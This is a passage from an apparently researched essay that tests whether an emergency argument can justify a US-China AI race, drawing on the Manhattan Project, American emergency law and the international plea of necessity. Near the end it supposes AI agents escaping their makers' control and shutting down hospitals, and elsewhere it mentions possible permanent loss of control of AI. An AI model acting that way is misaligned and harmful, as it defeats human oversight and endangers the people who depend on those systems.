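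Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, and that this had nothing to do with their competition in AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included this in its published account of the meeting.

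These talks weaken any claim that Washington has no alternative to racing, because a government that can propose joint limits on AI still has peaceful options. But they have so far built little of the trust that Katzke and Futerman's argument requires. None of the agreements reported so far limits how fast either country may develop AI or lets one inspect the other's data centres, and an unwritten promise about military operations gives neither side a way to check that the other is keeping it.

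Much of the goodwill is also personal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi the two countries would never have a problem as long as both men were in charge. Trump has only about two years left in office. They expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and China's suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November.

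## Whether the emergency would ever end

On Walzer's account, Britain's emergency was over by the summer of 1942, once Russia's resistance and America's entry into the war had opened another way to win. Bomber Command kept bombing German cities for almost three more years, but people could point to the events that had ended the emergency. An AI race may produce no such events, because a government can treat any position in the race as a reason to keep going.

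A country with a narrow lead must speed up because one theft or mistake could lose it, and a country with a wide lead must protect it. Anthropic's advice to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months describes a position to maintain and gives no end point. A country that falls behind has the strongest claim to an emergency. Winning would not end the emergency either, because the first superintelligence would not stop other countries from building a second. As chips and methods became cheaper, more countries could try, and the winner would have to monitor the world's data centres for as long as others could build one. The rules that Aschenbrenner would have China accept after an American victory are a mild form of this permanent monitoring.

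Aschenbrenner partly answers this, since he wants a lead wide enough for the leader to slow down. The crash programme could then end long before the monitoring did. But he does not say exactly how wide the lead must be, and slowing down shrinks it. Suppose a government declares an emergency when its lead falls below 12 months and ends it when the lead passes 18. If the rival catches up by one month for every two months of slower work, the lead will be back to 12 months after about a year, and any further loss will trigger a new emergency.

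A supreme emergency argument for an all-out AI race needs a termination condition, meaning a stated fact or date that would end the emergency and the measures it was used to justify. The Manhattan Project, which had no such condition, began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb and continued after Germany surrendered.

### The bomb after Germany

Physicists who had fled Hitler pressed for atomic research because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos, shared that fear. In a passage that Miller (2005) reproduces on his blog, Rotblat says he convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He never meant them to drop it, even on Germans.

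The fear of a German bomb weakened long before the American bomb was ready. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1994), British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb. They seem to have made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did say. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers 2002) describes how that fear faded as the war turned, while many Manhattan Project scientists began to worry about the post-war world instead. In May 1943 the project's Military Policy Committee favoured dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, partly because Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode.

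General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission code-named Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that German physicists had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. Goudsmit later wrote that when he told an army officer how wonderful it was that this meant the Allies would not have to use theirs, the officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

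In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat says that his whole purpose at Los Alamos disappeared once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. When he asked to leave, the head of intelligence there produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. It contained dates and details that Rotblat could easily refute, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless. He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The agreed story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of him in *Science*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

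Rotblat wondered why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. Most often they told him they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and wanted to put off any debate until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

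Rotblat also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was writing 40 years later and did not claim to remember the exact words. But Groves testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project he had come to see Russia as the enemy, and that he had run the project on that basis.

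Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down. Robert Oppenheimer later said that the scientists had never worked harder to speed it up than after the surrender. In July, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that the danger of an atomic attack on America, which had justified their work, had ended with Germany's defeat, and they asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. Truman apparently never saw the petition. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August, and estimates of the number killed by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

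Walzer thinks no emergency existed in 1945. In his view, Japan was a more ordinary aggressor than Nazi Germany, so the Allies did not need to insist on its complete overthrow. He calls the use of the bomb, without any attempt to negotiate first, "a double crime". Rawls, who had fought in the Pacific as an infantryman, reached the same verdict in a 1995 essay on the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, holding that the exemption he allowed Britain never applied to the United States in its war with Japan. Defenders of the bombing answer that the war was killing great numbers of people across Asia every month. That is a serious reason to want it to end quickly, but it is the kind of reason Walzer rejected when Harris used it to defend the raids on Germany after 1942.

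The United States was still at war with Japan and could lawfully develop a new weapon, so continuing the research was not itself an emergency measure. But the emergency had produced a bomb project, which cost about $2 billion, and an organisation whose members wanted to finish the work. Both outlasted the fear of Germany. The rival then changed again, this time to the Soviet Union, whose test in August 1949 ended the American monopoly on atomic bombs. Five months later Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb, which extended the race to a more powerful weapon.

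### National emergencies in American law

Congress has tried to set in advance how emergencies end. In 1973 a Senate committee found four old national emergencies still in force, according to Little at History.com. The oldest was the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. The committee also counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the president extra powers in an emergency.

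Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a president must give public notice of an emergency, which lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice of renewal. Congress also gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. It lost that power in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such votes were unconstitutional. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they could not override him, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

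The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to late June 2026. Trump had declared or renewed 47 of them in the previous year. The status of several others is unclear because no president has formally ended or renewed them. In August, Trump declared another emergency, over foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid.

The oldest emergency that presidents have kept renewing dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property ten days after the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but Trump was still renewing the emergency in November 2025. Iran remains a real danger, though not the same one that Carter declared. The United States and Iran have since fought a war, and according to JNS's *Trump: Iran has been waging war on America since 1979*,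 American ships were blockading Iran in November 2026.

Other emergencies have continued after the problem that caused them was solved. In 2001 George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep export controls in force after the law authorizing them expired. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, but Trump renewed the emergency in August 2025, when only a few leftover provisions still depended on it.

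The emergency that Bush declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 has been renewed for the 25th year in a row, this time by Trump, who cited a "continuing and immediate threat", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. Truthout also quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on a related Bush order that lets the government freeze the assets of suspected terrorists. She says nobody decided to make the system permanent, but "letting the authority lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was problematic".

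One emergency on the list, which Joe Biden declared in August 2023, concerns the progress of "countries of concern", by which he meant China, in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. He restricted American investment in those industries there, and Trump renewed the emergency two years later. The restrictions are an ordinary economic measure and can be justified without Walzer's argument. But Biden did not say what level of Chinese progress, or what American lead, would end the emergency.

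The courts have done more to limit what presidents may do in an emergency than to decide whether one exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the worldwide tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency statute, because Congress had not given him that power. Chief Justice John Roberts echoed Justice Robert Jackson's warning that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies," which Jackson gave in 1952 when the court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. The ruling did not end the trade emergency on which Trump had based the tariffs, and he renewed it the following month.

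Judges often treat an emergency declaration itself as a political question that they should not answer. Diamond, who works on energy and environmental law and is a critic of the administration, thinks courts should look harder when a president's reasons seem false. Some rulings suggest that they can. A judge Trump had appointed blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding that his reasons were "simply untethered to facts". Five courts also blocked his attempt to stop construction of offshore wind farms, despite the government's national security claims. Trump extended the energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation, and Diamond notes that one waiver in the Defense Production Act requires only a declared emergency. A judge reviewing its use would have hardly any legal standard to apply.

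### Schmitt, Agamben and Gross

American law has never defined an emergency, so in practice one exists when the president says so, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought this was true of every state. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that no law can list in advance every danger a state may face or what it must do to survive, so somebody has to decide when the ordinary rules no longer apply. That person holds the real power, regardless of the constitution. Schmitt added that the sovereign also decides whether the normal situation exists, so on his view the same person both starts and ends the emergency.

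Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933. That February, after a fire at the German parliament, President Hindenburg had used the constitution's emergency article to suspend civil liberties at Hitler's request. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945. In *July 26, 2026*, the historian Heather Cox Richardson (2026) sees Schmitt's idea in a remark Trump made in August 2025 about sending troops into American cities. She quotes him as saying that he could do anything he wanted if he thought the country was in danger.

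Schmitt was right that a legislature cannot foresee every danger, but that doesn't mean one person must decide. A constitution can let the president act first and require a different body to approve, and the person who declares an emergency need not be the one who ends it. Calo quotes the German theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, who wrote of moments of "ultimate necessities" that no law can control. Bonhoeffer joined the resistance to Hitler, and the Nazis hanged him in 1945. Unlike Schmitt, who thought the sovereign had the right to decide, Bonhoeffer thought that a person who broke the law at such a moment took on guilt.

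The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben accepts much of Schmitt's description and treats it as a warning. In *State of Exception* (2003), he argues that governments have used emergency powers so often since the First World War that the exception has become a normal way of governing. The state suspends the law without abolishing it, so people live under rules that officials may set aside at any moment. The American list supports this claim, as does Walzer's remark that supreme emergency had become permanent under nuclear deterrence.

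Some emergencies do end, though. The Covid emergency ended in April 2023, three years after Trump declared it, when Biden signed a resolution passed by Congress. Obama ended emergencies over Liberia and Burma. Agamben's suspicion also makes it hard to recognise a real danger. In February 2020, weeks before Covid overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy, his essay "The Invention of an Epidemic" described the country's measures against the disease as frantic and unjustified. The Covid emergency was easier to end than a technology race would be, because anyone could see deaths falling and people wanted the restrictions on their own lives lifted.

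In a 2003 article, Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a way for officials to break the law in an emergency without changing it, which he called the "extra-legal measures" model. Officials who believe that a disaster leaves them no lawful option may act illegally, but they must openly admit what they did. The public can then prosecute them or vote them out, or it can approve the act through a pardon or a law that protects them from punishment. Because officials cannot know the verdict in advance, they have reason to break the law only when they are sure of their case. The law stays as strict as before, so nobody can cite the act as a precedent.

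Abraham Lincoln did something like this at the start of the Civil War in 1861, when, without Congress's approval, he enlarged the army and suspended prisoners' right to challenge their detention. That July he told Congress that, whether or not these measures were strictly legal, he had acted out of necessity and trusted it to ratify them. Congress approved his military measures within weeks and passed a law on detention in 1863.

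Gross's model is close to Walzer's dirty hands, and under it each emergency measure comes to an end because the next illegal act needs a new defence. It would fit an AI race badly. Officials must disclose what they did, but racing encourages secrecy about what a country's laboratories can do. The public must also be able to judge the act afterwards, and if a hurried programme led to a permanent loss of control of AI, there might be nobody left with the power to judge. The model works better for smaller wrongs, such as seizing a company's computers for a month. Even then, a frightened public may approve too easily, and people abroad who bore the risk would have no say.

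### Five ways to end an AI emergency

A government that claimed an emergency over AI could commit itself in advance to one or more of the following conditions.

| Termination condition | Who would judge it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry date | Anyone with a calendar | Renew the measure or move it to another law |
| Verified fact about the rival | Intelligence agencies | Choose a new rival or a new fear |
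| Safety threshold | Developers or government testers | Change the threshold or the test |
| Treaty | The parties and their inspectors | Cheat or withdraw |
| Decision by an outside body | A court, legislature or expert panel | Withhold evidence or ignore the decision |

An expiry date leaves the least room for argument, but Trump's tariffs show that it may achieve little. After the Supreme Court ruled against him, he imposed new tariffs under a trade law that limits them to 150 days. On the day the limit ran out in July 2026, he announced replacements under another law, which has no such limit, Richardson reports. The yearly deadline in the National Emergencies Act is just as weak, because the president who benefits from the emergency can extend it alone. The American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stronger version in 2004. A legislature would have to vote every two months for an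 emergency to continue, and the majority required would rise from more than half to 60 percent, then 70, then 80, so a small minority could eventually end it. For AI, however, an expiry date would not depend on the danger, so the measure might lapse just as a rival was about to pull ahead.

A fact about the rival is closest to Walzer's own test, since he considered Britain's emergency over once the military situation changed. The Alsos mission established such a fact, but nobody in authority had promised to act on it. A government would therefore have to specify the fact publicly and precisely before anyone knew the answer. It might say that its emergency lasts only while a Chinese model outperforms the best American ones on agreed tests. By that standard there would be no emergency today, because none of the published estimates puts China ahead. The government could still claim that secret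 intelligence contradicted the results, or that the tests measured the wrong thing. Kennedy's missile buildup also went ahead after satellites had disproved the missile gap, so a programme can continue even after a published fact has removed the fear behind it.

A safety threshold, by contrast, concerns the harm that the race itself may do. Like the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, it would be a stated level of risk at which the government had to stop. The government could resume only when independent scientists judged that the risk had fallen. Developers can dispute any measurement, however, as Anthropic found with its own danger thresholds, and developers who choose the test can train their models to pass it. Outside evaluators with full access would make this harder, but scientists cannot yet measure the risk with much confidence.

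A treaty would remove the reason for the race if both sides kept to it, but to reach one, somebody has to give something up first. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and to dispose of its own bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted the controls, and the talks failed. Treaties also tend to let their members leave in an emergency. Under the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, either side could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its "supreme interests" at risk. The United States did so in 2002, mainly because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, which had never been party to the treaty. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way if a third country or a private company came close to superintelligence.

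An outside body can combine these conditions, for example by checking a fact about the rival on a fixed date. Arbitrators have set the dates on which a country's economic emergency began and ended. But an outside body can judge only the evidence it sees, and officials running a secret AI programme could silence employees or inspectors, as the intelligence chief at Los Alamos silenced the one scientist who said that the reason for the project had gone. So the body would need direct access to the programme, and people inside the programme would need legal protection to bring it evidence.

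It also matters what happens if the body does nothing. Many writers, including Somin (2026) in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, want Congress to rein in presidents' emergency powers. Under the present rules, a divided Congress prolongs an emergency by failing to agree. Several bills would make a national emergency expire after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it, so a deadlock would end the emergency.

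## What the plea of necessity in international law allows

A state that breaks an international obligation can sometimes plead necessity, the defence that the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. This is international law's closest equivalent to Walzer's supreme emergency. Judges and arbitrators have applied it in disputes over dams and gas bills, and a government that had to defend an AI race before them would face the same questions.

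The plea has a bad history. On 4 August 1914, as German troops entered neutral Belgium, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament that "necessity knows no law". He admitted that the invasion was wrong and promised to make amends once Germany had reached its military aims. Walzer wants leaders to admit guilt in much this way, but the admission did not help the thousands of Belgian civilians whom German soldiers killed in the following months.

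The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, tried to keep the plea while making it much harder to use. Its articles on state responsibility, finished in 2001, cover necessity in Article 25. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts generally treat Article 25 as customary law, which is unwritten law that binds all states.

### Articles 25 to 27

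Under Article 25, a state may not plead necessity unless its act was the only way to protect the interest at stake. According to the Commission's commentary, the plea fails if the state had any lawful alternative, even a costlier or less convenient one, and cooperation with other states counts as an alternative.

The interest must also be essential, but it need not be the state's existence. Governments have invoked the environment, the economy and public order. The peril must be grave and imminent. According to the commentary, some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger.

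The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the government owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The Commission's 1980 draft mentioned only the other state, and the international community was added later. The government cannot meet this condition by declaring that its own interest matters most, because the interests must be weighed reasonably from everyone's point of view.

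Even a state that meets all these conditions cannot plead necessity if the obligation itself excludes the plea or if the state contributed substantially to the situation.

One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British government bombed it to burn the oil still on board, and no government protested.

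Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that no state may depart from it. The Commission's 2022 list of examples includes the bans on aggression, genocide and torture and the basic rules of the law of war. Deliberately bombing civilians breaks those rules, so a British government that repeated the raids of 1942 today could not plead necessity. The plea would have a slightly better chance for Churchill's minefields, but Norway also had an essential interest in staying out of the war.

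Under Article 27, the state must go back to obeying the rule as soon as the necessity ends. It may also have to compensate others for their material losses, even if the plea succeeds.

### Self-defence and military necessity

Self-defence is a separate right from the plea of necessity. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets a state use force if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers would also allow force just before an attack, under a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster proposed in 1841. Webster was responding to a raid in which British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels. He wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

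In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq, saying that Iraq would use it to make atomic bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A data centre that might one day produce a superintelligence is at least as far from being an armed attack as Osirak was.

Military necessity, a principle of the law of war, lets armed forces do what is needed to defeat the enemy unless a rule forbids it. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg ruled that military necessity does not permit breaking the rules, in a case against German generals whose troops had shot thousands of hostages and prisoners in the Balkans.

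### The Danube dams

The leading case on necessity arose from a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams, locks and power plants on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned its share of the project, pleading "ecological necessity". Its officials feared that the project would spoil the groundwater, wipe out river wildlife and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

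The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on the case in 1997. It readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but it did not accept that the peril was established or imminent. The judges held that Hungary's serious doubts about the effects of the dams could not alone prove a peril. They said imminence "goes far beyond the concept of 'possibility'", but accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent once it is established as certain and inevitable.

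Hungary's own scientists had made that hard to show. In June 1989 a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported that nobody could make a trustworthy forecast without at least five years of monitoring after construction at Gabčíkovo. AI developers face a similar problem, since some evidence about a superintelligence may become available only after someone builds it.

The judges also found that Hungary had other options. It could have dumped gravel into the river to stop the bed from eroding, or treated river water to supply Budapest. These would have cost more, but the judges held that cost did not matter. The two governments were also negotiating, and the talks might have changed the project.

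Finally, the judges held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the peril had been real, because it had helped to bring the situation about. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, asked in 1983 for the work to slow down, asked in 1989 for it to speed up, and stopped it three months later. The judges added that a state is "not the sole judge" of whether it meets the conditions.

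Czechoslovakia lost part of the case too, because it responded unlawfully to the breach that Hungary had wrongly excused as an emergency. In October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 percent of the Danube's water into a canal that fed the Gabčíkovo plant. International law lets a state answer another's breach with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the other state comply, but the judges held that taking most of a shared river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

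### The survival of a state

International judges came closest to Walzer's doctrine in 1996, when the same court answered the General Assembly's question about whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The judges split seven to seven, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui broke the tie with his casting vote. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the court found that using the weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival was at stake.

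This passage gives weaker support for an emergency exemption than it may appear to. The court declined to answer the question, and Bedjaoui wrote separately that nobody should read the passage as allowing for the lawful use of nuclear weapons. Three of the judges who voted against it did so because they thought the weapons were unlawful in all circumstances. The passage also concerns self-defence, so it is little help to a state that has not been attacked. In the same opinion, the judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and conclude the negotiations.

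### One Argentine crisis, two rulings

In the 1990s Argentina privatised its gas companies and let them set their charges in dollars and raise them in line with American producer prices. Then its economy collapsed. By December 2001 almost a quarter of workers were unemployed, and a quarter of the population could not afford enough food to live on. Dozens of people died in riots, and the president resigned. In January 2002 the government passed an Emergency Law that ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and cancelled the gas companies' rights to dollar charges and the linked increases.

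American investors brought claims under a 1991 treaty between the United States and Argentina. Its Article XI allowed measures necessary for public order or for a state's "essential security interests". The cases went to arbitrators at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes.

In 2005 the tribunal in the case of CMS, an American investor in a gas pipeline company, rejected Argentina's plea. The arbitrators thought the crisis was severe but not a total collapse. They also found that Argentina had alternatives, such as direct subsidies to the people affected, and that its own policies since the 1980s had contributed substantially to the crisis. They awarded CMS $133.2 million, according to Kurtz (2007) in *ICSID Annulment Committee Rules on the Relationship between Customary and Treaty Exceptions*.

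A year later another tribunal, hearing a claim by the energy company LG&E, reached the opposite conclusion about the same crisis and treaty. The arbitrators found that the crisis had threatened Argentina's political and economic survival. They accepted that the government might have drafted its recovery plan in several ways but did not think this defeated the plea, because some measure covering the whole economy was necessary and the government had only days to write it. They also said the investors had not proved that Argentina helped cause the crisis.

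The LG&E tribunal then set dates for the emergency, which few governments do for themselves. It ran from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, which the arbitrators gave as the date of Néstor Kirchner's election as president. Argentina's obligations resumed the next day, when it should have restored the old charges or compensated the investors. The investors had to bear their losses from the emergency period, but Argentina still had to pay more than $50 million, according to IAReporter's *Looking Back*.

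Much of the disagreement came from mixing the necessity defence in Article 25 with the treaty's own emergency clause. In 2007 a committee reviewing the CMS award found that the tribunal had made a "manifest error of law" by reading Article 25's strict conditions into the treaty clause. The committee let the award stand because it had no power to correct errors of law. IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2018) concludes that a state relying on a treaty's emergency clause need not also satisfy Article 25. Later committees annulled two similar awards against Argentina, which left the standard unsettled, according to Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra*.

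### Security exceptions in trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, has a more permissive emergency clause. Under Article XXI, a government may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including "war or other emergency in international relations". For decades, governments disagreed about whether anyone else could review such a claim.

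A panel at the World Trade Organization (WTO) answered that question in April 2019. From 2016 Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing directly into Kazakhstan, forcing them to go through Belarus, and had banned some of them from crossing its territory at all. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that it alone could judge matters of its own security, and the United States supported it on this point.

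The panel disagreed with both and held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic disputes alone did not qualify. Russia still won, because its relations with Ukraine had plainly met that definition since 2014. The panel otherwise left Russia to judge its own security interests, as long as it acted in good faith and its measures were a plausible way to protect them. It added that the further a situation was from war, the more precisely a government would have to explain its interests.

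In December 2022 other panels ruled that a worldwide glut of steel was not such an emergency and could not justify American tariffs. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeals body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings never took effect.

In the same month, China complained to the WTO about American controls on advanced chips. The United States could cite tension over Taiwan as an emergency, but it might not need to. Article XXI also covers trade in goods meant, directly or indirectly, to supply a military establishment, and some of the chips would go to armed forces. A government can therefore defend a good part of its chip policy without claiming that its survival is at stake.

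### What a racing state might owe to others

Much of an AI race breaks no international obligation. A government that relaxes its own safety rules needs the plea of necessity only if doing so breaches an obligation to other states. The plea does not excuse an official who breaks domestic law.

Races can still conflict with existing duties. In the Danube case the judges repeated that states must make sure activities under their control respect the environment of other states. This duty requires proper care but not a guarantee against harm. In July 2025 the same court advised that the duty also covers the climate. It would probably cover a pathogen that escaped from an AI-run laboratory. It is less certain to cover damage by AI agents to foreign computer networks, but in 1949 the court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. In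 that case Albania had failed to warn British warships of mines in its waters, and 44 sailors died.

The right to life may create a broader duty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists disagree about how large the risk is. They interpret the duty to protect life in human rights treaties using the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against harm that may be irreversible.

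Their argument is plausible but untested. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, and they found little earlier work on whether states have such a duty over AI. They also note that the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, does not specifically address extinction. The duty would leave governments a wide choice of rules, so it would forbid reckless development more clearly than fast development. The main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, also binds the two rivals unequally. The United States is a party, although it denies that the treaty protects people outside its territory. China signed the treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

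If Druzin and colleagues are right, though, a racing state could not escape this duty by pleading necessity. The Covenant has its own emergency clause, which lets a government suspend some rights, but not the right to life, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. The duty would also apply even if the risk of extinction were uncertain, but an uncertain threat from a rival would not be enough to excuse a breach.

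If a government bombed a rival's data centre on a large enough scale, it would be committing aggression, and Article 26 rules out a plea of necessity for aggression. A cyberattack that quietly spoiled a training run might not count as force, so a government might plead necessity for the breach of sovereignty.

A future treaty on AI would create the clearest obligations. Its drafters could decide how easily a party could claim an emergency. If they copied the words "which it considers necessary" from trade law, each government would have wide discretion. If the treaty did not mention emergencies, a government would have to rely on Article 25 or on a right to withdraw.

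### Testing a race against Article 25

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit the size of training runs, and the United States then secretly exceeded the limit because it believed China was close to superintelligence. American independence is clearly an essential interest, and the peril to it would be grave if Aschenbrenner is right about what superintelligence could do.

Imminence would be harder to prove. The American government would need evidence of an actual Chinese project and of what it was about to achieve. Photographs of a hidden data centre and records of its chips might be enough, but forecasts that differ by several years would not be. The Danube judges were more willing than Walzer to treat a distant danger as imminent, but only if it was certain to arrive.

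The government would also have to show that breaking the limit was the only way to avert the danger. It could instead ask for an inspection or guard its models and nuclear forces better. If China had seriously broken the treaty, the United States could lawfully suspend it and would not need the plea. The LG&E ruling helps the government somewhat, because the arbitrators accepted that a government with days to act need not prove that its exact plan was the only possible one. But an AI race takes years, so there is time to try the alternatives.

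The condition about other states' interests is a bigger problem. If superintelligence lets its owner dominate every rival, an American one would threaten China's independence as seriously as a Chinese one would threaten America's, and if people lost control of it, every other country would suffer too. Advocates can weaken this objection by arguing that superintelligence would be less powerful, but that also undermines their claim of grave peril.

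The rule that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation would probably be enough to defeat the American plea. American companies lead the race, Chinese laboratories learn from their models, and American officials have told the world for two years that the winner takes everything. The government could answer that private companies did most of this, but the Danube judges said that Hungary had contributed "by act or omission", and a failure to regulate is an omission. The same rule would be a problem for China, though a smaller one, because China has mostly been following. If each government has substantially helped to create the danger that the other fears, neither can plead necessity, whichever has the better cause.

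A country outside the race would have a much stronger plea of necessity. If AI agents running in a foreign company's data centre escaped their makers' control and began to shut down hospitals, the host government might break an investment treaty by switching the centre off for a month. But it would have done little to cause the danger, and it would be acting on its own soil against an attack already under way. It could turn the power back on when the agents were gone and pay the owner if arbitrators decided it should.

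The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, are unlikely to have to defend an AI race before a judge. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting rebels there, and China has not given general consent. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on nuclear weapons, but that opinion would not bind either government.
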